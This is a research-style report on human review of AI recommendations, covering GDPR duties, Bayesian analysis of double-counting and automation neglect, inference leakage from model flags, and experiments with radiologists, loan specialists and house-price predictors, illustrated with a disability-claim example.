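Transparency is the only duty that a human decision partly reduces. The GDPR's specific requirement to explain the logic involved applies to solely automated decisions, but the general duty to inform people remains. The GDPR also requires an impact assessment when an organisation systematically and extensively evaluates people by automated means and bases significant decisions on the results. That provision does not contain the word "solely", so an insurer that runs every disability claim through a model would probably need an assessment whether or not a case manager makes the final decision. Under the 2018 guidelines, the insurer should record in the assessment how much human involvement the process has and at what stage.

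A human reviewer can add compliance work, because the insurer must justify and secure the reviewer's access to the file as well as the model's. The insurer could pass the test of meaningful involvement on every claim and still break the law by sending the vendor a data field the vendor did not need.

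## Theory: what divided information does to accuracy and to privacy

A case manager can pass every legal test of meaningful involvement and still decide claims worse than he would have without the model. Whether he does depends on how much of his own evidence the model has already used and on how he combines that evidence with the model's recommendation. A few simple numerical examples show how this happens and how much a recommendation can reveal about records the case manager never saw.

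### The ideal reviewer

Theorists compare real reviewers with an ideal one, called a Bayesian decision-maker, who knows how common each outcome is and how often each piece of evidence accompanies it. The ideal reviewer updates beliefs by the rules of probability and chooses the decision with the best expected result, so no real person, model or team can do better on average with the same information. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines the value of a piece of information as how much it improves the ideal reviewer's expected result.

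Extra information cannot make the ideal reviewer's decisions worse on average. Suppose this reviewer has read Ruth Amsel's file and then receives a recommendation. The reviewer can always ignore it and decide as before, and changes the decision only when that improves the expected result. A sound recommendation can still mislead the reviewer on a particular claim.

Real reviewers could also ignore the model, but they don't know when they should. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, prove that for squared error and some other common ways of scoring mistakes, the effect of a recommendation splits into two parts:

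*gain from the model = value of what it adds to the reviewer's information − cost of using it badly*

The value is never negative, but the loss can exceed it, in which case the reviewer would have done better alone. A vendor's advertised accuracy measures neither, because it describes the model working by itself. A model that reads the same X-ray as an expert radiologist may be very accurate but add almost nothing to what the radiologist already knows.

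### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease before anyone looks at the scan. A radiologist reads the scan and puts the odds of disease at 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. The model reads the same scan and reaches the same odds.

If the model picked up exactly what the radiologist did, its output adds no information and the correct odds remain 4 to 1. If the two readings came from independent evidence, the radiologist should multiply their odds, which gives 16 to 1, or a probability of 94%. A radiologist who multiplies the odds when both readings come from the same scan commits signal-dependence neglect, which economists call correlation neglect.

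The extra confidence would do no harm if the radiologist would treat the patient anyway. But suppose treatment is worthwhile only above odds of 3 to 1, and the radiologist has side information, a blood test result that is three times as common in healthy patients as in sick ones. That result divides the odds by 3.

| How the radiologist uses the scan | Odds from the scan | Odds after the blood test | Probability | Treat? |
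|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts it once | 4 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 | 57% | No |
| Counts it twice | 16 to 1 | 5.3 to 1 | 84% | Yes |

Without the model, the radiologist would have made the right decision. The radiologist had a relevant blood test that the model lacked and gave it the proper weight, but the duplicated scan reading outweighed it. So a reviewer can have useful side information, take it into account, and still make a worse decision because of the recommendation.

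Multiplying the finished odds works only because the example starts from even odds. With a rare disease, the reviewer has to start from the low background rate and count it only once. Amin and colleagues consider a disease that affects 0.1% of patients, with a doctor and a model that each catch 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. One flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%. Two flags raise it to 83.1% if they come from independent evidence. If both come from the same X-ray and repeat each other, the probability stays at 6.5%. The doctor can't tell from the flags alone which figure is right.

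### How much overlap is too much

In most real cases, the reviewer already has some but not all of the model's evidence. Amin and colleagues treat evidence as a pool of small cues and define overlap as the share of the model's cues that the reviewer already has. When overlap is below one half, a recommendation helps even a reviewer who ignores the overlap completely. When it is above one half, a recommendation helps such a reviewer only if the model reaches a minimum quality, and a weaker model makes the reviewer less accurate.

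Their formulas show that the range of model precision in which a reviewer and a model together beat either alone can be narrow. Precision is the inverse of variance, so noisier evidence is less precise. Suppose the reviewer's evidence is exactly as precise as the background knowledge everyone starts with, and the reviewer already has 67% of the model's cues. Combining the two then helps only if the model's evidence is between 68% and 110% as precise as the reviewer's. Below that range the reviewer should work unaided, and above it the model should decide alone. If the reviewer already has 75% of the model's cues, there is no level of model precision at which the two together beat either alone.

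In the arrangement where the model sees less, the case manager can read all seven fields that the model uses on Amsel's claim, so the overlap in her file is total. The model contributes what it has learned statistically from thousands of earlier claims, which no case manager can keep in mind. The case manager's telephone call gives him cues the model lacks, but it does not reduce the overlap, because overlap is the share of the model's cues that he also has.

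*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to yes-or-no decisions and accounts for how much weight the reviewer gives the model. When the reviewer's and the model's information overlaps heavily, improving a weak model can make their joint decisions less accurate, because a stronger signal gives the reviewer more evidence to count twice. Giving the model too little weight (automation neglect) partly protects against this. A reviewer who ignores the overlap is at risk once it passes 50% if they give the model full weight, but only above 75% if they give it half weight.

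In the scan example, suppose the radiologist gives the model's reading a quarter of its full weight in log odds. The scan then counts for 5.7 to 1 instead of 16 to 1. The blood test lowers the odds to 1.9 to 1, and the radiologist correctly withholds treatment. But if the model's reading had come from separate evidence, the correct odds would have been 5.3 to 1, and the same caution would have left a sick patient untreated. Training reviewers to trust a model more can therefore raise or lower accuracy, depending on how much the model's evidence overlaps with theirs.

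Kong and colleagues also tested the theory on data from online workers who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The workers answered first alone and then with help from GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, two models from 2024. Their accuracy rose from 61.2% alone to 82.4% with help. They gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the ideal weight, and the data ruled out that they completely ignored its overlap with their own. GPT-4o alone scored 88.4%, against 85.1% for the workers it assisted.

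Too little weight was clearly the larger problem there, but the estimated overlap was only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, so double-counting could do little damage. The workers also had no case file or telephone call to draw on. Economists have found signs of double-counting among radiologists, whose evidence overlaps far more with the model's.

### Two sound estimates can combine badly

Even a reviewer free of these biases can lose accuracy by combining their own judgment with the AI's. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) consider parties whose probabilities are calibrated, meaning that 90% of the cases they rate at 90% turn out positive. They prove that any fixed rule for combining such probabilities into a yes or no sometimes does worse than the least accurate party, unless it essentially always follows the same party.

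Here is a small case of the failure, with 35 disability claims. Each estimate is the probability that the claimant is entitled to benefits.

| Claims | Case manager's estimate | Model's estimate | Entitled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 90% | 90% | Yes |
| 3 | 90% | 40% | No |
| 3 | 40% | 90% | No |
| 2 | 40% | 40% | Yes |

The case manager and the model are both perfectly calibrated. The case manager gives 30 claims a 90% chance of being valid, and 27 of those claimants are entitled. He gives the other five a 40% chance, and two are entitled. The same figures hold for the model. If each approves every claim rated above 50%, each gets 30 of the 35 right.

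If the insurer follows whichever party is more confident, it wrongly approves all six claims on which they disagree, wrongly refuses the two at the bottom, and gets only 27 right. Averaging the two estimates also gets 27 right. Someone who had studied past disagreements would notice that the claimants in those cases were never entitled, refuse all six, and get 33 right. That pattern appears in records of how the two parties' estimates relate to each other and to the truth, but not in either party's own track record.

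Peng and colleagues find one safe exception, which is to follow one party by default and let the other override only when certain. Being 95% confident is not enough. This rule resembles a common defence of human review, that the person is there to catch obvious mistakes. But the case manager may be certain that Amsel lifts boxes without being certain that she cannot work.

### When different information should help

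The most optimistic theoretical results come from simulations in which the person and the model have different information. In *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making*, Rastogi, Liu and colleagues (2022) list access to different information as one of several possible sources of gains from combining people and models. They simulated an outcome that depended equally on ten features, plus some noise. The simulated human and model shared some features and divided the rest equally, and an idealised procedure took the best weighted average of their predictions.

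The combination beat both parties, and its advantage shrank as they shared more features. Simple averaging shows why. With no shared features, each party lacks five, and averaging their predictions cuts the expected squared error from 6 to 3.5. With eight shared features, each party lacks one, and averaging cuts the error from 2 to 1.5. When no features are shared, an ideal Bayesian would add the two predictions instead, because each covers a different half of the outcome, and would reduce the error to 1, which is all noise.

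The simulation optimises the weights, but a case manager has to set them by judgement. Rastogi and colleagues warn that a real person may not be as accurate as their idealised combination.

Guo and colleagues propose a way for an organisation to estimate the possible gain using its own records. An analyst trains one predictor on reviewers' past decisions and another on those decisions plus the model's output, then compares the results of acting on each. The difference is the complementary information that the model provides to these reviewers.

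In a test of the measure, 421 people estimated house prices from six features, two of which were hard to interpret because their names and values were disguised. They then revised their estimates with help from one of two models. One model used all six features, with noise added to lower its accuracy, and the other used only the four that people could understand. The models were almost equally accurate, but the six-feature model contained more than twice as much complementary information (4.61% against 2.00%).

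People gained only slightly more from the six-feature model, which reduced their average percentage error by 6.24 points, than from the four-feature model, which reduced it by 5.96, and the margins of error overlapped. An explanation that highlighted where the model went beyond what people already knew widened the gap to 6.94 against 5.31. So people could benefit from the different information, but mostly didn't until an explanation pointed it out. The researchers had built this information advantage into the task, and house prices are an easier subject than disability.

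Guo and colleagues found a larger loss in existing data on spotting fake videos, where people's final decisions lost much of the information in the AI's predictions. The predictions carried about 65% of the available information value, people's unaided judgements about 15%, and their judgements after seeing the predictions only about 30%. In a chest X-ray example, by contrast, models and radiologists' written reports each contained useful information that the other lacked.

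An organisation often doesn't know how good its model is, especially after an update. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, show that a reviewer in this position can still be sure of gaining if the two parties' errors are negatively correlated, so that the model tends to guess too low where the reviewer guesses too high. The reviewer also has to be confident that the model's output tracks the truth at least a little. If errors may be positively correlated, a guaranteed gain requires

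*c < t × n*

where *c* is the largest plausible covariance between the two parties' errors, *t* is the smallest plausible covariance between the model's output and the truth, and *n* is the share of variation in the reviewer's own estimate that is noise. An excellent reviewer has a small *n*, which leaves little room for shared error. In that situation, the main justification for using the model is that the reviewer is not very good.

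In practice, human and AI errors tend to be positively correlated. Byun and Wilder compared GPT-5 models with human forecasters and found an error correlation of 0.96 on a general forecasting benchmark and 0.22 on predictions about 43 social science survey experiments. They then tried prompts designed to make the model's errors differ from the humans' errors. With a prompt that restricted the information the model relied on, the benchmark correlation was 0.97. The correlation was negative for only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and task, which asked for contrarian reasoning about the survey experiments.

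Withholding data from a model is a stronger measure than telling it what to rely on, so those results don't settle what an access split would do. But a model and a person who see different fields can still make the same errors. If the diagnosis code that goes to the model and the letter that goes to the case manager come from the same surgeon, the surgeon's mistake will lead both wrong in the same direction.

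Splitting data can also lose information that exists only when the parts are combined. Suppose a claim is genuine only if the knee named on the form matches the knee on the scan, and half of all claims fail this test. The model has only the form, and the case manager has only the scan. Knowing whether one document shows a left or right knee doesn't help predict whether the other matches, so each can only put the probability of a match at 50%. Exchanging those estimates doesn't help, though anyone with both documents could check for a match immediately.

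*Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in abstract form and identifies a condition that rules it out. Roughly, whenever the pooled data would allow a better forecast than a constant guess, at least one party's own data must also allow some improvement on that guess. Under that condition, two parties can exchange predictions over several rounds, without revealing the underlying data, and match the accuracy of a reference class of models trained on the pooled data. One motive for the work is that law or contract often prevents healthcare organisations from sharing records.

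The result is encouraging in principle for dividing access to data, but the guarantee applies to a procedure in which both parties repeatedly exchange and revise their estimates and learn from outcomes. It doesn't cover a case manager who receives one recommendation and clicks "approve" or "refuse".

### Counting who sees what

The privacy defence is easier to check with a count. In a file of 12 fields, one party's access to one field counts as one "field view".

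| Arrangement | Fields the model sees | Fields the reviewer sees | Field views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Both see everything | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Model sees less | 5 | 12 | 17 |
| Each sees a different part | 5 | 7 | 12 |

Whether dividing the data reduces exposure depends on the baseline. If an insurer gives the model five fields and the reviewer all 12, there are 17 field views in total. The insurer can truthfully say that this is 29% less exposure than the 24 views there would be if both saw all 12 fields, but a claimant can also truthfully say that it is 42% more than the 12 views there were when only the reviewer saw the file.

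The baseline should depend on the decision being made. If the insurer is deciding whether to introduce a model, the fair baseline is the reviewer working alone, and by that measure the model adds exposure. If it has already committed to a model and is deciding which data to give it, full access is a reasonable baseline. Privacy assessments that start from full access without explaining why deserve some suspicion, because almost any restriction looks good by comparison.

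A model that decided alone on five fields would produce only five field views. When the model sees less than the reviewer, the reviewer accounts for 12 of the 17 field views, so the human involvement that European law encourages is also the larger source of exposure. Splitting the file brings the total back to 12, and no single party holds all of it, but the reviewer again cannot see the model's inputs, which creates a legal difficulty.

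The count is crude because it gives the psychiatrist's letter the same weight as the policy type and leaves out intake clerks, auditors and anyone at the vendor who can open the model's inputs. It also assumes that people know only what they have read.

### What a flag gives away

Suppose the model sees more than the case manager. One in ten claimants has an illness record that the model uses and the case manager cannot open. The model flags claims that are likely to involve a long absence, and it flags 60% of claimants with the record and 10% of the others. Among 1,000 claimants, that gives:

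| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the illness record | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Does not have it | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

A case manager who knows these rates should put the probability of an illness record at 10% before seeing the model's output and at 40% (60 out of 150) after seeing a flag. This inference leakage also affects the 90 flagged people who have no such record, because they fall under the same suspicion.

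The standard measure of average leakage makes this look negligible. Information theorists measure uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For a fact with probability *p*, the uncertainty is

*H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)*

At a probability of 10%, the case manager's uncertainty is 0.469 bits. A flag raises the probability to 40%, which is closer to 50%, so uncertainty rises to 0.971 bits. Without a flag, the probability drops to 4.7% and uncertainty falls to 0.274 bits. Weighting these two values by how often they occur (15% and 85%) gives an average of 0.378 bits. The average leakage is the difference between 0.469 and 0.378, about 0.09 bits.

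Both figures are correct, but the average covers everyone, including the 850 unflagged people about whom the case manager learns little. For a flagged claimant, the estimated probability has quadrupled. An assessment that reports only the average would leave out this larger effect on flagged claimants, the people most affected.

Amin and colleagues show that mutual information, the quantity behind that average, also equals the value of a signal to an ideal reviewer when the organisation scores probability forecasts by log loss. Log loss is a standard measure that penalises confident mistakes heavily. The same calculation therefore measures both how much the flag helps the reviewer judge Amsel's ability to work and how much it exposes her psychiatric history to him.

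Making the output coarser can limit leakage. A message with *k* possible levels can carry at most log₂(*k*) bits. A yes-or-no recommendation carries at most one bit, a four-level rating two, and a whole-number percentage from 0 to 100 about 6.7. A percentage like the 78% on Amsel's claim can therefore carry much more information than a bare "refuse", and a written explanation can carry more still.

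The limit protects detailed information better than simple facts. Identifying one of 10,000 equally likely diagnoses takes about 13.3 bits, far more than the one bit that a yes-or-no answer can carry. But whether someone has the illness record contains only 0.469 bits of information, so a single answer could reveal it completely if the model flagged everyone with the record and nobody else. Ten yes-or-no recommendations about the same claimant can together carry up to ten bits.

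### The price of hiding it

A recommendation can be informative about the claim and reveal nothing by itself about the illness record. In *Private Private Information*, He, Sandomirskiy and Tamuz (2021) work out the most informative recommendation that stays statistically independent of a sensitive attribute, such as a job applicant's age or a borrower's health. Requiring independence removes no useful information if the attribute is unrelated to the outcome, but it removes more the more closely the two are related.

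In the example, independence requires the same flag rate in both groups. A crude way to achieve this is to suppress 50 of the 60 flags among people with the record, so that 10% of each group is flagged. The case manager's estimate then stays at 10% after a flag. This removes 50 warnings, a third of the total, all about people with the illness. The system has to look up who has the record to suppress the right flags, so leaving the record out of the model would not have the same effect.

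Even this protection can fail later. Suppose the original 150 flags were all correct and nobody else had a long absence. A claimant who received no flag but stays off work for a long time must then be one of the 50 whose flags were suppressed. A case manager who reviews the claim two years later and knows how the system works can therefore infer the illness record with certainty. As He and colleagues note, two independent signals may not stay independent once someone knows the outcome.

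An organisation might instead accept a little leakage and cap it. *Privacy-Constrained Signals* (Xu and Zhao, 2025) develops a general theory of the most informative messages that respect a limit on what readers may learn about a sensitive fact. For example, the limit could be that no recommendation may raise the estimated probability of an illness record above 20%. The construction first releases the permitted amount of information about the sensitive fact, with as little else as possible, and then adds information that reveals nothing further about that fact.

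Differential privacy is the best-known limit of this kind. It adds random noise so that changing a person's data can change the probability of any output by at most a fixed factor. If the insurer's system reverses the model's output at random on one claim in four, changing Amsel's record can change the chance of a flag by at most a factor of three, and no flag can more than triple the odds that she has the illness. The odds rise by less than that in this example, because a flag raises the case manager's estimate from 10% to 17%, compared with 40% without the noise. Average leakage falls from 0.09 bits to about 0.02.

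The noise severely reduces accuracy. Of the model's 150 flags, the system removes about 37, and it adds about 212 false ones. The case manager sees roughly 325 flags, and only about a third of them come from the model. Noise is much less of a problem in statistics about thousands of people, where random errors largely cancel out, and He and colleagues observe that work on differential privacy concentrates on such aggregates. Errors can't cancel out in a single disability claim, so there would be a one-in-four chance that the case manager saw the opposite of the model's recommendation for Amsel.

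## Experiments that vary what the model and the reviewer know

Researchers have run experiments to test how much a reviewer's side information helps in practice and how well people use it, questions that theory leaves open. They vary what reviewers know or what the model shows them, then compare the decisions.

### Radiologists with and without the patient's history

The most detailed of these experiments concerns chest X-rays. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 professional radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for US healthcare providers. The model was CheXpert, an image classifier that other researchers had trained on 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. It uses only the image and gives a probability for each of 14 findings.

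Radiologists usually have the patient's clinical history as well, including the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The history can resolve ambiguities in the image. For example, a cloudy patch on the lung could be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough points towards pus from pneumonia, while cancer becomes more likely if the patient has no cough.

The model lacks this history partly because of privacy law. Large collections of X-rays exist, but histories are much harder to assemble for training because HIPAA compliance requires someone to review written records by hand. The experiment therefore reproduces a real division in access to data.

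The researchers showed radiologists the X-ray alone, with the history, with the model's predictions, or with both. This two-by-two design can show what the history adds, what the predictions add, and whether either makes the other more useful.

Radiologists vary widely in skill and are expensive to hire, so the researchers compared each radiologist's own work under different conditions. They did this in three ways because each has a weakness that another avoids.

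| Design | Radiologists | What each radiologist did | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | Read 60 patients, 15 under each condition, with no patient repeated | Cannot show how a radiologist's view of one patient changes |
| 2 | 33 | Read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart | Might be distorted if radiologists remember earlier predictions |
| 3 | 35 | Read 50 patients without the model and then again with it | Cannot separate the model's effect from that of a second look |

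The three designs gave similar results. In the second design, radiologists moved towards predictions they could see in the current session but not towards those from earlier sessions, which suggests that the two-week gap worked.

The 324 cases came from Stanford University's healthcare system. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, and where tests exist, doctors order them for only some patients. The researchers therefore asked five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai to read each X-ray with its history and give a probability for each finding. A finding counted as present if the average exceeded 50%, so "accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with the panel. Because the panel had read the histories, this standard slightly disadvantages a model that had not. The main results held under other standards, including one restricted to cases where the panel's view was clear.

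The main analysis covers two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. For each, the radiologists gave a probability and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

The researchers compared the model, CheXpert, with the radiologists using the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that the model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen patient with a finding than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. CheXpert scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of its predictions with the radiologists' own readings would have scored 0.88, better than 86% of them.

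The clinical history reduced the average distance between the radiologists' probabilities and the expert standard by 4.0%. That distance was about 22 percentage points, so the improvement was a little under one point. This small gain confirms that the radiologists had useful side information. It also shows how much accuracy an organisation would lose by hiding the history from them.

The model's predictions didn't help on average. Radiologists who saw them took about 4% longer and gave probabilities 18.3% closer to the model's, but no closer to the experts'. The history didn't make the predictions more useful, since the effect of having both was statistically indistinguishable from the sum of their separate effects. This counts against the usual defence of an access split, because the history improved the radiologists' judgements about as much whether or not they saw the model's predictions.

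### Why good predictions did not help

The average effect was flat because large effects in opposite directions offset each other. Predictions improved the radiologists' judgements when the model was confident that a finding was absent, and worsened them when the model was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but worsened the judgements of those who had already been confident, and usually right, that nothing was wrong.

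To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues used the cases that the same radiologist had read with and without the model. They estimated a rule for how the radiologists changed their minds:

*log odds after the prediction = 0.26 × evidence from the model + 0.88 × log odds before it*

An ideal reviewer would give both terms a weight of 1. The radiologists gave the model's evidence a weight of 0.26, much less than they gave their own, which shows automation neglect. The rule also fitted best when "evidence from the model" meant everything in the prediction, as though the radiologist had never seen the X-ray. An ideal reviewer would count only what the prediction added to the radiologist's own reading. Failing to do this is signal-dependence neglect, and it produces double-counting.

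The two errors together can leave a radiologist either too cautious or too confident. Suppose a radiologist's own reading puts the odds of a finding at 4 to 1, and the prediction would multiply the odds by 10 for someone who had not seen the image. With the estimated weights, the radiologist ends up at about 6 to 1. The correct odds would be 40 to 1 if the model had detected something entirely separate, but still 4 to 1 if it had detected only what the radiologist already saw.

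A prediction can even move the radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. When the model's predictions fell between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised their own estimates on average, whereas an ideal reviewer would have lowered them. A prediction of 40% is, on its own, a warning if the finding is usually rarer than that. But a radiologist who has already noticed a suspicious patch might reasonably expect a higher figure from the model if the patch were serious, so 40% should be mildly reassuring.

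The researchers sorted the assessments by what would happen if the radiologists treated the prediction as independent evidence. In the table, a negative number means the prediction brought the assessment closer to the expert standard, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Effect of treating the prediction as independent | Share of assessments | Change among radiologists | Change for an ideal reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
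| Moves the right way, and not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Moves the right way, but too far | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Moves the wrong way | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

The radiologists' gains and losses almost cancel out when weighted by their shares. The ideal reviewer's changes average about −0.08, which would remove roughly a third of the usual distance from the experts. The model's predictions therefore contained much information that these radiologists could have used.

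During training, the researchers told the radiologists that the model used only the X-ray, showed them its output for 50 example patients, and required them to answer comprehension questions correctly. Ignorance of the model's inputs therefore does not explain the result. Only 16% thought the model was inaccurate. Offering some radiologists a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

The averages also hide variation among the radiologists, 48% of whom improved with the model. A manager would have trouble identifying them, because later analyses cited by Agarwal and colleagues found that neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit, although radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more.

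The evidence for the particular mental errors is weaker than the evidence that the predictions failed to help. The researchers randomised who saw the predictions and history, but they inferred the errors from a statistical model that they had not registered in advance. The experiment is also a poor guide to how well current models read X-rays, because CheXpert dates from 2019 and an earlier version of the paper reported the same main results in 2023. A more accurate model would not necessarily stop radiologists from double-counting, because they would still be looking at the same image. The experiment also does not show the effect of months of practice with feedback.

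### Loan specialists and a simpler recommendation

If reviewers handle a detailed prediction badly, an organisation could show them less of it. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) tested this in *Calibrated Coarsening*. The 149 loan specialists who completed the experiment had an average of 12 years' experience. They decided whether to approve real past loan applications to the lender Home Credit, and earned 10 cents for each correct decision. The researchers knew whether each borrower had repaid on time.

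The specialists saw the size of the loan and its repayments, the applicant's age, income and time in their current job, and three credit scores. After ten practice cases, each specialist made ten decisions under each of five conditions:

- no model output;
- the model's full score, a probability of repayment from 0 to 100;
- a yes or no stating whether the score was above 30;
- a yes or no stating whether it was above 50;
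- a yes or no stating whether it was above 70.

The yes-or-no signal at 50 worked best. Specialists who saw it made the right decision 74% of the time, 4 percentage points more than with the full score and 6 points more than with no model. The full score was not significantly better than no model. Specialists also decided about 7% faster with the signal at 50 than with the full score, taking 42.6 seconds per application.

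Dreyfuss and Hoong say the gain arises because the specialists tend to give the model too little weight. A specialist who doubts an applicant may ignore a score of 51 but follow a score of 95. When the threshold is 50, both scores produce the same "yes", so the score of 51 becomes more persuasive. Most of the improvement came from fewer wrongful refusals, especially where the specialists' own estimates were close to 50–50.

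The choice of threshold was essential, since signals set at 30 or 70 did about as well as no model. According to the theory behind the experiment, the threshold should be near the score at which someone who knew only the model's score would switch from refusing to approving. That score was 50 because the bonus treated both kinds of mistake equally. A lender that loses more from a default than it earns from a good loan would need a higher threshold.

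The specialists in this experiment had no useful information that the model lacked. The model had access to everything on their screens, and once its score was known, their own opinions did not help predict repayment. Following the model alone would have been right 82% of the time, so even in the best condition the specialists lowered accuracy by 8 percentage points. Dreyfuss and Hoong argue that this lack of extra information is becoming common as models take in more kinds of data.

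A yes-or-no signal could be less suitable for Ruth Amsel's case manager, who does have side information. He should override a 51% prediction much more readily than a 99% one, but he would see only "refuse" in both cases. *Paternalistic Information Design* (Braghieri, 2026) examines this trade-off in theory. Less detailed information can lead people with biased judgement to better decisions, but in some situations it necessarily loses some of the value of the full information. The problem is hardest to fix in decisions where an ideal reviewer would gain most from the information.

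Simpler signals may also protect privacy better, because they reveal less about hidden data. Dreyfuss and Hoong did not measure this. They studied only the quality and speed of decisions and the demand for each kind of help. Home Credit's records include details of applicants' families and education that the specialists could not see, and the researchers could have asked the specialists to guess these details with the full score and with the yes-or-no signal.

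Reviewers may also prefer the full score to a yes-or-no signal. When the specialists could choose, 69 asked for the full score, 45 for a yes or no, and 35 for no help from the model. Half of those who had performed best with a yes-or-no signal still chose the full score.

The applications came only from people who had received a loan, because nobody knows whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The experiment therefore shows how specialists judge borrowers whom a lender has already accepted, an easier group than applicants as a whole.

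### Reminding people what the model cannot see

An organisation could instead keep the full prediction and tell reviewers which facts the model lacks. Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, with 664 people who predicted house prices. The participants saw eight facts about each house and a prediction from a model that used only five of them. The model lacked the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating and a rating of the building's materials and finish.

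Some participants received no reminder about the missing facts. Others received a single message at the start, and a third group also saw the missing facts highlighted beside every house. Everyone practised on 12 houses, learning the true price after each, and then predicted the prices of 12 more without feedback.

Without the repeated reminders, people with more experience browsing for homes tended to distrust the model and rely on their own reading of the facts. The reminders made them more likely to start from the model's figure and adjust it for what the model lacked, as the designers of an access split hope reviewers will do.

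Neither kind of reminder made their predictions significantly more accurate overall, however. All three groups did better than the model, with an average error that was smaller by about $17,500 without reminders, $15,600 with the single message and $20,200 with repeated reminders. Among less experienced participants, the single message increased errors. Holstein and colleagues suggest that these people adjusted poorly because they knew the model lacked something but were not continually reminded what it was.

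The experiment is encouraging about side information, because participants used the facts the model lacked well enough to beat it, and many worked out the importance of those facts without prompting. But the task was much easier than judging a disability claim. It involved eight tidy facts, two of which were obviously informative. Participants also learned the true price of every practice house within moments, whereas a case manager may wait years to learn whether a refusal was wrong, and often never finds out.

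The experiment also had no group of people working without the model. The results show that people with the model's help beat the model alone, but not whether they would have done as well or better without it. In the radiology experiment, comparing people with and without the model's help exposed the problem.

Side information may be harder to use when several people hold different pieces of it. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,475 participants worked in 281 groups to choose a host city for an imaginary sporting event. The facts that identified the best city were spread unevenly among the members, so a group had to share them to find it. Some groups had a human facilitator, some had the language model GPT-4o as facilitator, some received a single message urging them to share information, and some had no help.

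GPT-4o's facilitation did not significantly improve the groups' final choices. Groups shared substantially more information, but still not enough. Because GPT-4o managed the discussion rather than recommending an answer, the result applies only indirectly to a person reviewing a model's recommendation. It is relevant to organisations that split a file among a medical adviser, a claims manager and a model, and expect them to combine the information through discussion.

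### Sending each case to the model or to a person

If people are bad at combining a model's predictions with their own information, an organisation could let the model decide some cases and have a person decide the others without seeing its predictions. Agarwal and colleagues used their radiology data to estimate when this would be better than showing radiologists the model's prediction for every case.

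The researchers considered three ways of handling a patient: the model alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist with the model's prediction. The model would first read every X-ray, and its prediction would determine which of the three was used. Each radiologist's reading cost about $10, and the model's reading cost nothing. The researchers varied the cost assigned to a missed finding and estimated from the radiologists' recommendations that a false alarm cost about half as much.

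For cloudy areas in the lungs, the model should decide nearly every case if a missed finding costs less than $100. As that cost rises, radiologists should decide more of the uncertain cases, up to 51% of all patients. In most of those cases, the radiologist should not see the model's prediction. The most accurate arrangement made fewer costly mistakes than having a radiologist read everything, and it saved $4.90 of the $10 per patient.

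Under this recommendation, the model decides the cases where it is confident, because a radiologist adds least there. Even where its predictions improved the radiologists' work, the model alone was more accurate than the radiologists with its help. Radiologists who combined the information correctly should instead handle many more cases with the prediction in front of them. The recommendation therefore depends on the errors these radiologists made, and good training could make it obsolete.

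The analysis considers one finding at a time, although a real X-ray can show several. It also assumes that radiologists would behave as they did in the experiment, but they might read X-rays differently if they knew they were seeing only the cases that were difficult for the model.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) later tested that change in practice by asking people to decide whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. The language model GPT-4o estimated the probability that each statement was true without access to the internet, while participants could search the web and find information the model lacked.

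The researchers first measured how accurately 1,501 people judged statements at each level of the model's confidence. They used those results to design several arrangements, which they tested on new participants, who made 80,000 judgements under five of the six arrangements below. They calculated the accuracy of the model alone from its predictions.

| Who decides | What people learn from the model | Share correct |
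|---|---|---|
| People decide every case | No individual prediction | 68.9% |
| People decide every case | The full probability | 72.3% |
| People decide every case | One of three levels | 72.5% |
| The model decides every case | Not applicable | 73.3% |
| The model decides confident cases, people decide the rest | No individual prediction | 74.7% |
| The model decides confident cases, people decide the rest | The full probability | 74.9% |

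Dividing the cases between people and the model beat both people with the model's help and the model alone. Showing people the model's probability for the cases they received added 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. In the version with the full probability, the model decided whenever its probability that a statement was true was below 33% or above 69%.

Participants added value when the model's probability was in the middle range. At 50%, where following the model would have been no better than tossing a coin, they were right 62% of the time. But they searched less when the model's confidence was high, spending about 40% less time on a statement it rated as certainly true than on one it rated at 50%.

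That drop in effort is especially concerning when access is split, because reviewers often have to go and find their side information. Amsel's case manager knew about the lorries only because he had phoned her. If he had first seen a confident recommendation to refuse, he might not have called.

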